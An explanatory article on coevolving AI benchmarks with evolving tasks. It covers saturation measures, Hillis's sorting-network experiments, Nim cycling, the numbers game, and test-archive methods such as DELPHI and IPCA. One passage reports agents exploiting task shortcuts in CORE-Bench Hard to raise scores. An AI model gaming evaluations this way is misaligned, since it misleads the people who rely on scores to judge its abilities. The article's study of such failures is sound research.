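# Coevolving AI models and the tests that measure them

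## Why fixed tests wear out, and what it means to evolve them

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI models and compare the scores. Benchmarks are useful mostly because the tasks stay the same, so scores from different years can be compared. But fixed tasks also make benchmarks wear out, because models improve until every good one passes nearly all of the tasks.

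One response is to let the tasks change along with the models. In a coevolving test, a program adds to a store of tasks by altering old ones, and uses the models' passes and failures to decide how to alter them. The term "coevolve" comes from biology, where two species coevolve if each adapts to changes in the other. Researchers used this method in 1990 to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. By 2026 researchers were applying it to large language models.

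### Saturation

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test covering many academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They gathered 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts and accepted a question only if leading models failed it. On the full exam the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. In November 2026 Anthropic released a model that scores 74.2% with tools, according to the results table on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

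The two figures are not fully comparable. In 2025 the models only reasoned and answered under a standard prompt, and they started at a disadvantage because the exam's makers had removed questions that such models could answer. Still, most of the exam's headroom has gone in under two years. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

A test can still be useful when scores are high, as long as it separates the models. Anthropic's table lists four models on the exam with scores from 57.2% to 74.2%, a gap wide enough to tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores cannot be reliably separated statistically and are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar scores well below that ceiling, the benchmark has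 only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can overtake people and still differ from one another.

To measure this they take the top five models on a benchmark with n test items and compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

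SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance would produce. R is the actual gap between first and fifth place divided by SE. When the top five are level, R is 0 and the index is 1. As they spread out, the index falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

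The first line of the formula divides by √n, where ordinary statistics would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results, but this treats the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam as if they were 50. The 17-point gap between the highest and lowest of Anthropic's four scores then comes to 1.8 standard errors, which gives a low index of about 0.04. Dividing by the full 2,500 would make the same gap nearly 13 standard errors. The index therefore gives a lower estimate of a test's resolution than a textbook calculation would. It also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test on which five models all score about 20% would look just as saturated as one on which they all score about 98%.

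Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from those that major developers cite in their own model reports. The youngest was a month old and the oldest nearly ten years. Twenty-nine, or about half, scored 0.7 or more, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The figure of about half is rough. When the researchers varied the index's settings, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than half of them stayed in the same band.

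Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to saturate more slowly, although part of that link is built into the formula, since a larger n shrinks the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap. Expert-written benchmarks also saturated more slowly, and a few of them, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, remain unsaturated after years of use. But expert-written and crowdsourced benchmarks differ in age, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Saturation was slightly more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old against 42.9% of those under two, but chance could explain the difference.

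Several popular safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Tests with free-form answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests, and tests built from templates about as often as tests without them. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better only because they were newer. Keeping test questions private did not seem to help either, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, far too few to tell.

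Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing tests regularly. Their main example is Dynabench, a platform that keeps collecting new questions designed to defeat current models. Their argument is reasonable, but their data do not test it because Dynabench is not among their 60 benchmarks.

### Mastered, or just too blunt?

Suppose the five best models all score 98% on a test of three-digit addition. They may all have mastered addition, in which case the test has nothing left to measure and can be retired. Or they may still differ in some way that matters but that the test can't detect. The scores look the same in both cases. Akhtar and colleagues treat the first case, mastery, as good news and the second, lost resolution, as a reason to revise the test.

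There is now fairly direct evidence that tests often wear out because their scores lose resolution and no longer separate models that differ. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored existing runs of eight benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step work on a computer. Most such benchmarks reduce a whole run to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, where each solution earns a contest score, the ten best agents have clearly different scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass/fail results differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests discard.

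Faulty tasks can also mislead by letting agents raise their scores through shortcuts that don't demonstrate mastery. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the computations in published papers, and top accuracy on it has levelled off. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that a search of the agents' logs found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts that agents could exploit.

Hu concludes that on fixed tasks, a higher bar only moves the problem, while graded credit fixes it. This challenges the whole project of evolving harder tasks. The conclusion seems right where a task yields a quantity, such as a speedup, but graded credit does not help much when a question has one correct answer. In that case, the test's ability to distinguish between models has to come from the choice of questions.

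Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple model of that choice. A task's power to separate models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the task, c is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a function with a single peak at zero. A task therefore separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If it is far easier, they all pass; if it is far harder, they all fail. The last factor, z, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how predictable the task has become, for instance because it has leaked into training data. As c rises, a fixed set of tasks slides down the easy side of the peak, and only new tasks near the current c can restore the signal.

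Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of such tasks rises ever more steeply with difficulty, because few people can write hard ones. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates a related expense: having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A program that wrote hard tasks by itself would completely change these costs, though the tasks might not be good.

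### The loop

A coevolving system works in rounds. It holds its tasks in a *task archive*, the stored collection to which new tasks are added as a run goes on. Scoring every model on the whole archive would soon cost too much, so each round uses only some of it, the *active tasks*. Suppose four models attempt four of these:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
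| Add two three-digit numbers | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| Multiply two three-digit numbers | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| Name the weekday of a given date | fail | fail | pass | fail | 25% |
| Factor a 40-digit number by hand | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |

The last column shows each task's *pass rate*, the share of models that solve it. With a single model, the pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. Each model's column is its *skill vector*, the list of its passes and fails, one per task.

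Now the system selects models. A, B and C tie on total score with two passes each, and D comes last. But A and B have identical skill vectors, while C can do something that neither of them can. *Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, rather than one best solution, so it would keep C and either A or B. The system then produces the next set of models from the survivors, for example by random changes, merging or further training. Some systems skip this step and hold the models fixed, but AC/DC evolves language models and tasks together.

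Next, a *task writer*, which may be a simple mutation rule or a language model, alters an existing task, the *parent task*, to make a *child task*. It adjusts the child's difficulty based on the parent's pass rate, a step called *difficulty adaptation*. Every model can add two numbers, so the child of that task might be to add twenty. No model can factor the 40-digit number, so the child of that task might use a six-digit number. Multiplication already splits the models evenly, so its child only needs to be different, such as a long division. If every task were as easy as the addition, or every task as hard as the 40-digit factoring, the models would all score the same and there would be no basis for selecting among them, a state called *disengagement*.

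Before it stores a child task, the system should check that the task is *valid*, meaning solvable, clearly stated and scored correctly. A task can have a pass rate of zero because it is very hard or because its answer key is wrong, and you can't tell which from the pass rate alone. Humanity's Last Exam had the same problem, because its first filter kept whatever questions the models failed. About 13,000 questions got through that filter, and human experts then had to review them. An automatic loop that rewards low pass rates without such a review will tend to collect broken tasks.

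Finally, a rule determines whether the child enters the archive. It might require that the child differ enough from the tasks already there, or that some models pass it and others fail. Then the models attempt the new set of active tasks, and the next round begins.

### Three jobs for the same loop

People use this loop to find better solutions, to train models and to measure models. These uses are easy to confuse because the methods are so similar.

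In a search for better solutions, the tasks are temporary aids. Someone who wants a good sorting network can check the finished network separately, on every possible input if necessary, and then discard the tasks that helped produce it. Training is more demanding, but researchers can still check the trained model independently, on an ordinary fixed benchmark. A few broken tasks along the way do little harm if the model improves anyway.

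In measurement, the goal is the score on the evolved tasks, and success at the other two jobs does not show that this score is meaningful. Suppose a model learns mathematics from tasks whose difficulty the system adjusts so that the model always passes about half. In January it passes half of the multiplication problems, and by June it passes half of a much harder set. The training has worked, and an outside exam would show it, but the loop's own score is 50% on both dates.

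A subtler problem is that the tasks in the archive were chosen based on how a particular group of models did on them. A new model from another laboratory might find those tasks easy because it lacks that group's weaknesses, without being better overall.

So people who build an evolving test have to check some things that people who build a search or a training method can largely ignore. They have to check whether the tasks stay hard as the models improve, or whether the system ends up *cycling*, with models and tasks returning to earlier states and the models losing and regaining abilities. They also have to check whether the tasks stay varied. A task writer can hit any difficulty target by asking for longer and longer multiplications, and the archive will then grow without measuring anything new.

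Replacing tasks can also make scores hard to compare over time. It causes *drift*, a change in what the test measures or in what a given score means, so a rise from 40% to 60% may reflect better models or easier tasks. One way to link scores across versions is to keep some tasks, called *anchor tasks*, unchanged from one version to the next.

The hardest question is whether the difficulty reflects what models can do. A model may fail to add twenty numbers because it cannot keep track of a long calculation, which is worth knowing, or because the instructions require an unusual answer format, which mostly isn't. The pass rate is the same either way, so the evidence has to come from outside the loop, through people who inspect the tasks and other tests of the same skill.

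## Sorting networks and the test lists that evolved against them

W. Daniel Hillis, of the computer company Thinking Machines, was the first to coevolve solutions with the tests used to score them. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990), he searched for small sorting networks by evolving two populations, one of networks and one of short lists of inputs for them to sort. A list scored points whenever a network failed on its inputs.

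### What a sorting network does

Picture four horizontal wires, each carrying a number from left to right. A comparison connects two of the wires and swaps their numbers if the larger one is on the upper wire. The network below makes five comparisons, which are enough to sort any four numbers. Here it sorts 3, 2, 4, 1:

| Comparison | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
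| Wires 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Wires 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Wires 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Wires 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Wires 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first four comparisons always bring the smallest number to the top and the largest to the bottom, and the last one puts the middle two in order. The sequence never depends on the numbers, so engineers can build it directly into a circuit. Fewer comparisons make the circuit cheaper and usually faster.

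Checking a network is much harder than running it once, because sixteen numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion different orders. But a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything, so those sequences are the only tests it needs. To see why, suppose a network wrongly puts a 7 above a 5. If we replace every input larger than 5 with a 1 and every other input with a 0, the comparisons put the new inputs in the same places as the old ones, so a 1 comes out above a 0 and the network fails this test too. A four-input network therefore needs only 2⁴ = 16 tests, and a 16-input network needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

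Some tests reveal much more than others. If you remove the last comparison from the network above, it sorts 12 of the 16 sequences and fails only on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. Anyone who tested it only on some of the other 12 would see no errors.

Running all 65,536 tests on a single finished network is easy. But Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time, over thousands of generations, and testing them all fully would have taken about 4.3 billion trial sorts per generation. The program had to score the networks on a small sample of inputs, so the choice of inputs mattered a great deal.

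Hillis chose 16 inputs because people had worked on that size for decades and had been surprised several times. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 comparisons, and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, reduced this to 63, which many people again took to be the minimum. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the best known in 1990.

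### Evolving the networks alone

Hillis first evolved networks without evolving the tests. The program stored each network as two sets of genes, like the paired chromosomes of an animal. Each set had 60 positions, and each position held two wire numbers specifying one comparison. The program built the network by going through the positions in order, adding the comparison once where the two sets agreed and adding both comparisons where they differed. A network could therefore have from 60 comparisons, which would match Green's record, to 120. Evolution could start with long networks and shorten them as the two sets came to agree.

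Hillis also gave the search a head start. Most of the smallest known 16-input networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so he started every network with them and filled only the remaining positions at random. Evolution still had to find the second half of the network, which is a hard problem.

In each generation, the program tried every network on a random sample of inputs and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. The program then discarded the lower-scoring half and bred the rest, mixing the genes of two parents and changing about one site in a thousand at random. Each network had a place on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. Networks mated only with others nearby, and the offspring took their parents' places, so different regions could develop different designs.

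Usually one design, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread until each filled its own region. Crosses between regions mostly failed, and progress stopped. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than Bose and Nelson's from 1962.

Hillis blamed this partly on local optima, meaning designs that nearly any small change makes worse, even though better designs exist further away. The tests had also become too easy. After a few generations, which took only minutes, almost every viable network sorted most of the inputs, so the scores hardly separated them. Modern benchmarks saturate in much the same way, though more slowly.

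### Evolving the tests as well

Hillis then added a second population to the same grid. Each member was a list of 10 to 20 inputs, with its own genes. In each generation the program ran every network on the list at the same grid location. The network did well if it sorted the inputs, and the list scored one point for each input that the network failed to sort. The lists then went through their own selection, mating and mutation. Hillis called the networks hosts and the lists parasites.

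The program changed the lists at random rather than deliberately making them harder, and those that exposed more faults left more offspring. This worked without any check on the tests because any sequence of numbers has a correct sorted order, which a good enough network will produce. A program that writes questions for language models may write some that have no correct answer, or that even a good enough model could not answer.

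With evolving tests, the best network had 61 comparisons. It beat Shapiro's record and fell one short of Green's.

To see why the tests helped, suppose most networks in a region share a design that fails on 10 of the 65,536 inputs. A random sample of 20 inputs will include one of those ten about once in 330 tries, so the fault has almost no effect on the networks' scores. But a test list that contains one of the ten will score against every network with that design. The list's offspring spread through the region, and some gain more of the ten inputs. Networks with the common design now score badly, so rarer designs get a chance to breed even if they sort fewer inputs correctly overall.

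The test lists evolved mainly to expose whichever faults were most common, which kept any one imperfect design from taking over. Hillis found that populations with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas those with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands. Testing also took less computation, since a few well-chosen inputs were enough to score a network.

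The evidence for this is rather thin. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, complains that Hillis's paper has no proper measurements and that its judgements seem intuitive. Hillis says the runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster, but gives only the single best network from each method, not the number of runs or a typical result. Runs without evolving tests lasted up to 5,000 generations, while those with them went on for much longer. Hillis could reasonably count the longer runs as a benefit of testing that takes less computation, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better tests and how much from extra time.

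Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without letting them evolve. The paper leaves out those results because the evolving tests were more interesting. The evolving tests clearly worked, but perhaps tests that changed without evolving would have done nearly as well.

Anyone can confirm the final network's size by counting its comparisons and running it on all 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s to check that it sorts them. Scores on the test lists would be useless for this check, because a network that fails on ten of those sequences sorts 99.98% of them but would score zero on a list made up of those ten.

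### Keeping old opponents

Hillis's program kept no archive of old test lists. Once networks could sort everything on a list, that list tended to die out, and later networks could lose the ability to sort its inputs without lowering their scores. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed saving old tests, along with better ways to score players and choose their opponents. They tried their methods on games, where each strategy can serve as a test for the others. They used three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles.

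Their scoring method, *competitive fitness sharing*, gives each test a fixed number of points and divides them equally among the players that beat it. Suppose each task in the previous section's table is worth one point. All four models pass the addition, so each gets a quarter of a point. A and B get half a point each for multiplication, and C gets a whole point for naming the weekday because no other model can do it. C was tied with A and B but now leads with 1.25 points to their 0.75 each, and D has 0.25. A player with a rare ability is therefore more likely to survive, and the population is less likely to face a test that none of its members can beat.

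*Shared sampling* saves computing time by playing only a few of the opponents. As Casas describes it, the program starts with the opponent that won most often in the previous generation, then adds opponents that beat the players the first one lost to. Suppose opponent P beat players 1, 2, 3 and 4, Q beat players 1, 2 and 3, and R beat only player 5. If there is room for two, the program picks P and R, even though Q won more games than R, because P beat every player that Q beat.

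The *hall of fame* is a simple kind of task archive. The program saves the best opponent from every generation, and new players play against these saved opponents as well as the current ones.

A small version of Nim shows why this matters. There are six objects, each player takes one or two at a time, and a player who cannot move loses. The trick is to leave your opponent a multiple of three. If they then take one, you take two, and if they take two, you take one. Benford and Lehre (2026), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, give three strategies for this game that beat each other in a circle. Each makes a single mistake, in bold here:

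| Objects left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number to take | 1 | 2 | any | 1 | 2 | any |
| Slip-2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slip-4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 2 | any |
| Slip-5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 |

Slip-2 beats Slip-5, Slip-5 beats Slip-4, and Slip-4 beats Slip-2, whoever moves first. Now suppose that a system replaces its test every month with one that defeats the latest model, and then finds a new model that beats the new test:

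| Month | Current test | Model that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Slip-4 | Slip-5 |
| February | Slip-2 | Slip-4 |
| March | Slip-5 | Slip-2 |

The March model wins every game against the March test, but it would lose every game against the January test, Slip-4. In April, Slip-4 returns and the model loses. The system can repeat this sequence forever, with each model scoring 100% on its own month's test and no model getting any better. This is a simple case of cycling, which the next section analyses.

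A hall of fame would have kept all three tests. If the March model plays each of them twice, moving first once and second once, it wins both games against Slip-5, loses both against Slip-4, and wins one of two against its own copy, for three wins out of six. A strategy that makes no mistakes, and takes one object whenever six or three are left, wins five out of six. The two would have tied with two wins each against the March test alone.

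Nim, like sorting, has an exact standard for comparison, because mathematicians know what perfect play is. According to Hester's course slides on the 1997 paper, runs stopped once they reached it. A blog post, *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005), quotes a passage that seems to come from an earlier paper by Rosin and Belew, reporting that it took about 150 million games to find a perfect strategy with well-chosen settings. For much of that time, one population was trying strategies with the wrong first move. These strategies could never be perfect, but they were hard for current opponents to beat if the rest of their play was good.

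Casas reports an objection to the hall of fame from Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots in 1998. They argued that as old opponents accumulate, players are under less and less pressure to deal with the current ones. After 1,000 generations, a program that draws ten opponents from its hall of fame at random, with equal chances for each, will include none from the latest ten generations about nine times out of ten.

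Chasing robots are harder to measure than sorting networks or Nim players because nobody knows what perfect play would be. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish progress against current opponents, against earlier opponents and against all possible opponents. Testing robots against a hall of fame of earlier opponents measures the second kind. To estimate the third, they use opponents from separate evolutionary runs, which the robots under test have never met.

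In a comparison of a hall of fame with three other methods on simulated predators and prey, all four made general progress in the long run, but a method without an archive did best. It trains copies of some robots against 10 opponents and, every 20 generations, tests them against all 80 in the opposing population. A copy can replace an existing robot only if it does better against all 80, so improvements that work only against the 10 training opponents are unlikely to be kept.

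## The numbers game and the choice of which tests to keep

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduced the *numbers game*, in which each player is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. A player's quality is therefore obvious, unlike that of a chasing robot. The program that evolves the players receives only the result of each match, but the researchers can also see the numbers.

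In the simplest version, each player has one number, and the higher number wins. A player with 70 beats one with 60, and a player with 20 beats one with 10, so a win doesn't show how good either player is. If two populations both decline from 70 to 20 at the same pace, each can keep winning half its matches. Watson and Pollack therefore distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an outside measure.

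### How the game goes wrong

In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) used a version of this game to study disengagement. They evolved two populations of 25 strings each. Each string was made up of 100 digits, each a 0 or a 1, and its number was its count of ones. All the strings started as all zeros. In each generation, every string played five random opponents from the other population, and those with the best results bred. The population that played the part of the tests had an advantage because its mutations produced a 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in the other population.

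In a typical run, the tests got so far ahead that every test beat every player. With every score tied, the populations drifted back towards 75 and 50 ones, the levels that random mutation alone would produce. One such period lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500, when a lucky mutation closed the gap. The tests had perfect scores throughout, even as their true quality fell.

When players have two or more numbers, a population can improve one and neglect the rest, which is called *overspecialisation*. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, De Jong and Pollack (2003) built a version of the game, *compare-on-one*, that encourages this. It compares a player with a test only in the position of the test's highest number. The player (9, 2) passes the test (8, 1), because 9 is at least 8, but fails the test (1, 3), because 2 is less than 3. If every surviving test has a higher first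 number than second, the players' second numbers no longer affect their scores. Then (9, 2) and (9, 7) score the same, and mutations can lower a player's second number without lowering its score.

The game can produce cycling too. In one version, each match compares the players on whichever number they are closest on. Start with a population of (2, 1):

| Current player | Player that beats it | Number compared | Result |
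|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | second | 2 beats 1 |
| (4, 2) | (1, 3) | second | 3 beats 2 |
| (1, 3) | (2, 1) | first | 2 beats 1 |

As with the Nim strategies, the population is back where it started after three replacements.

Outside the numbers game, researchers usually have to infer these failures from match results. Bader-Natal and Pollack (2004), in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, used results from whole generations instead of just the best player in each, which let them tell progress from disengagement, cycling and the loss of old abilities.

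### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

In Hillis's system, the most successful test list was one that no network could pass. Cartlidge and Bullock changed this incentive. They divided each test's number of wins by that of the best current test, which gives a value x between 0 and 1, and then set the test's fitness to

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

The fitness is highest when x equals λ, a setting that the researchers choose between 0.5 and 1. They compared three values:

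| Wins relative to the best test (x) | Fitness, λ = 1 | Fitness, λ = 0.75 | Fitness, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With λ at 1, the hardest test gets the highest fitness, as in Hillis's system. With λ at 0.75, a test gets the highest fitness if it wins three quarters as often as the hardest one. With λ at 0.5, the hardest test gets a fitness of zero.

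Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run described above with the same random numbers, but switched λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250. The long disengagement did not happen. When they used 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both reached higher true quality. Making the tests easier helped the tests improve too, because selection can favor better tests only when opponents' results differ from one test to another.

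As λ falls, however, the populations tend to settle at a mediocre level where all players and tests win some matches and face little pressure to improve. The best λ also depends on how large the tests' advantage is, which can change during a run. *Dynamically Adapting Parasite Virulence to Combat Coevolutionary Disengagement* describes a later attempt to adjust λ as the run proceeds. The formula can prevent disengagement but not repair it. If every test already beats every player, the tests all have an x of 1 and therefore the same fitness, whatever λ is.

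Competitive fitness sharing, described in the previous section, does not solve the same problem, because there are no points to share when no player beats any test. Cartlidge and Bullock note that Juillé and Pollack, who evolved rules for classifying strings of 0s and 1s, had to limit the difficulty of their tests even though they used sharing.

### Which models does a test separate?

Tests with a moderate pass rate can still be redundant. If the same half of the models passes each of a hundred multiplication problems, the last 99 add nothing to a comparison of those models.

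De Jong and Pollack therefore judge tests by the models they separate. A test makes a *distinction* between two models if the first does better on it than the second, which for a pass/fail test means that the first passes and the second fails. The order matters, so "A over B" and "B over A" are different distinctions. Suppose three models take four tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Distinctions |
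|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | none |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | A over C, B over C |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail | A over B, A over C |
| 4 | fail | pass | fail | B over A, B over C |

Test 1 makes no distinctions, so we can drop it. Test 2 only puts A and B over C, but test 3 also puts A over C and test 4 also puts B over C, so we can drop test 2 as well. We have to keep tests 3 and 4, because only test 3 puts A over B and only test 4 puts B over A.

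If these four are the only possible tests, tests 3 and 4 form a *complete evaluation set* for the three models. A set of tests is complete if it makes every distinction between the models that any possible test could make. A complete set needs at most one test per distinction. Twenty models have 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so 380 tests are always enough, even if there are billions to choose from.

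One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. De Jong and Pollack proved that model A dominates model B on the results of a complete evaluation set exactly when A dominates B on the underlying qualities, such as the hidden numbers in the numbers game. A complete evaluation set therefore compares models as well as direct knowledge of those qualities would.

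The theorem assumes that one model is better than another in some underlying quality if and only if at least one possible test gives the first model a better result.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose A does at least as well as B on every test in the set, but B is better in some hidden quality. By the assumption, some possible test gives B a better result than A. The set is complete, so it must contain a test that does the same, which contradicts what we supposed about A. The rest of the proof is similar.

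The guarantee applies only to the models at hand. Suppose a new model D passes tests 1 and 2 but fails tests 3 and 4. D is better than C, but only test 2 distinguishes them, and we have dropped it. C and D both score zero on the two tests we kept.

The set also preserves dominance but not average scores. C's score falls from 25% on the four tests to zero on the two that remain. Rankings by number of passes can change too. If we add ten more tests that only A passes, A leads B by 13 passes to 3. But the new tests make no new distinctions, so we can drop them all, which leaves A and B tied again. That is reasonable if the ten tests all measure the same skill, but a user who cares about ten separate skills would want to see A's lead.

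The choice between averages and distinctions is partly practical. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) compared four scoring methods on a problem small enough to run every possible test, checking how well each method's scores matched the scores on all tests. The most promising approach combined the average score with a measure of how informative the tests are.

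### DELPHI

The theorem does not provide a way to find the right tests. In principle, a program could generate tests at random and keep every one that makes a new distinction. It would eventually have a complete set, provided every possible test had some chance of appearing. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm, *DELPHI*, is a faster approximation that does not guarantee a complete set.

In each generation, DELPHI makes altered copies of its models and tests and runs every model on every test. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes all the distinctions the parent makes and at least one more. A new model replaces an existing model only if it dominates the existing model on the current tests.

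De Jong and Pollack tried this on compare-on-one and on an easier game, *compare-on-all*, in which a player passes a test only if each of its numbers is at least as high as the test's corresponding number. They measured progress by the players' lowest number, which stops rising if the population overspecialises. Each mutation changed two numbers. In the hardest version, which had five numbers per player, 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, and the drop was usually larger than the gain.

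On the easiest version, compare-on-all with two numbers, every method made some progress and DELPHI made the most. On the hardest version, averaged over 100 runs, only DELPHI and one variant kept improving. Both let a new test replace only its parent. In the other methods, a successful new test could push out unrelated ones, and some of the five numbers ended up without tests. The parent rule protects variety because a test of the first number can't replace a test of the fifth unless that test is its parent.

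DELPHI's strictness can also stop it from making progress. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, De Jong (2004) ran DELPHI on a version of compare-on-one that rounds every number down to a multiple of 0.25 before each match. A player that improves from 0.30 to 0.45 gets the same results as before, so it doesn't dominate the old player and DELPHI rejects it. DELPHI had made steady progress on the ordinary version but failed on this one.

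### Archives that forget

De Jong's alternative, *IPCA*, accepts new models more readily. It stores any model that no other model dominates, unless its results are identical to another's, and removes a model only when another dominates it. In the example above, IPCA would store both A and B, whereas DELPHI would never replace A with B, because B fails test 3. IPCA also stores any new test needed to show that a new model is worth keeping, and it never removes a test.

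This guarantees that if one stored model can pass every test in a group of stored tests, there will always be a stored model that can. Every change to the archive also adds a group of tests that no single model could pass before. In de Jong's experiments, IPCA made steady progress even with the rounded numbers, though on the ordinary game it was slower than DELPHI. The same search without the archive quickly got worse. But the test archive grew throughout the 10,000 generations, and every new model has to take all the tests in it.

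Discarding the easier tests is the obvious way to save space, but it can make the system lose abilities, as a simple example from De Jong shows. Suppose the only model passes test X and fails test Y. Because Y is harder for this model, X looks redundant and the program removes it. Then a new model arrives that passes Y but fails X. The new model looks strictly better on the remaining test, so it replaces the old one. Now no model in the system can pass X, and the loss goes undetected because X is no longer among the tests.

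To make this less likely, *LAPCA*, which de Jong introduced in 2004 as a more compact version of IPCA, keeps some weaker models. It sorts the models into layers. The top layer contains the models that no other model dominates, the next contains those dominated only by models in the top layer, and so on. LAPCA keeps a fixed number of layers, along with enough tests to separate models in the same or neighbouring layers.

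Adding layers delays forgetting but can't prevent it altogether. Suppose LAPCA keeps three layers and the weakest stored model is the only one that fails addition. As better models arrive at the top, that model drops out of the bottom. Every remaining model can add, so the addition test no longer separates any of them, and LAPCA removes it. A new model can then enter without being able to add, if it does well on the other tests. After enough new arrivals, none of the stored models may be able to add.

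LAPCA limits the number of layers but not the number of models in them, so its archive may still be large. *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* (Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2010) compared it with IPCA on compare-on-one, giving each algorithm a million matches. LAPCA did better than IPCA with two numbers per player and worse with three. With five, neither made much progress on the players' lowest number. So many models were undominated in that game that LAPCA's layers grew large, and it used most of its matches to test the archive. It completed only 41 to 105 generations, depending on the number of layers, compared with about 345 for IPCA. Earlier research had found LAPCA better than IPCA on a similar problem, possibly because that version of the search also combined pairs of parents.

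*MaxSolve*, which de Jong published in 2005, instead looks for the model with the highest expected utility, meaning the best chance of passing a test drawn at random. This lets it keep fewer models, since it no longer has to keep a low-scoring model just because that model can do something the others can't. A model that passes 90 tests out of 100 beats one that passes only the other ten, and the second model's rare abilities may disappear. This suits someone who wants the best all-round model, but not someone who wants a record of everything models can do.

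Jaśkowski and Krawiec's own method, *COSA*, saves space by looking for tests that measure the same skill at different levels. For example, Nim with one pile of one object and another of three has 144 strategies but only nine opponents that differ as tests, as de Jong explains in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*. These nine fit on two scales, and a player's position on both determines its result against all nine. COSA works out such scales from the results so far and keeps about one test from each, plus a few more to separate the best models. On compare-on-one, its archives stayed small and it made more progress than either IPCA or LAPCA. However, each player in compare-on-one is a short list of separate skills, which suits COSA, and Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether practical problems are similar.

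### When results are noisy

All of these methods treat a single result as a fact about the model. That is safe in the numbers game, because the same match always ends the same way. But a language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a better result does not always mean a better model.

Suppose two equally good models each pass any given task 90% of the time. The chance that the first passes a task and the second fails it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Over 50 tasks, the chance that this happens at least once is over 99%, so each model will almost certainly appear to have some ability that the other lacks.

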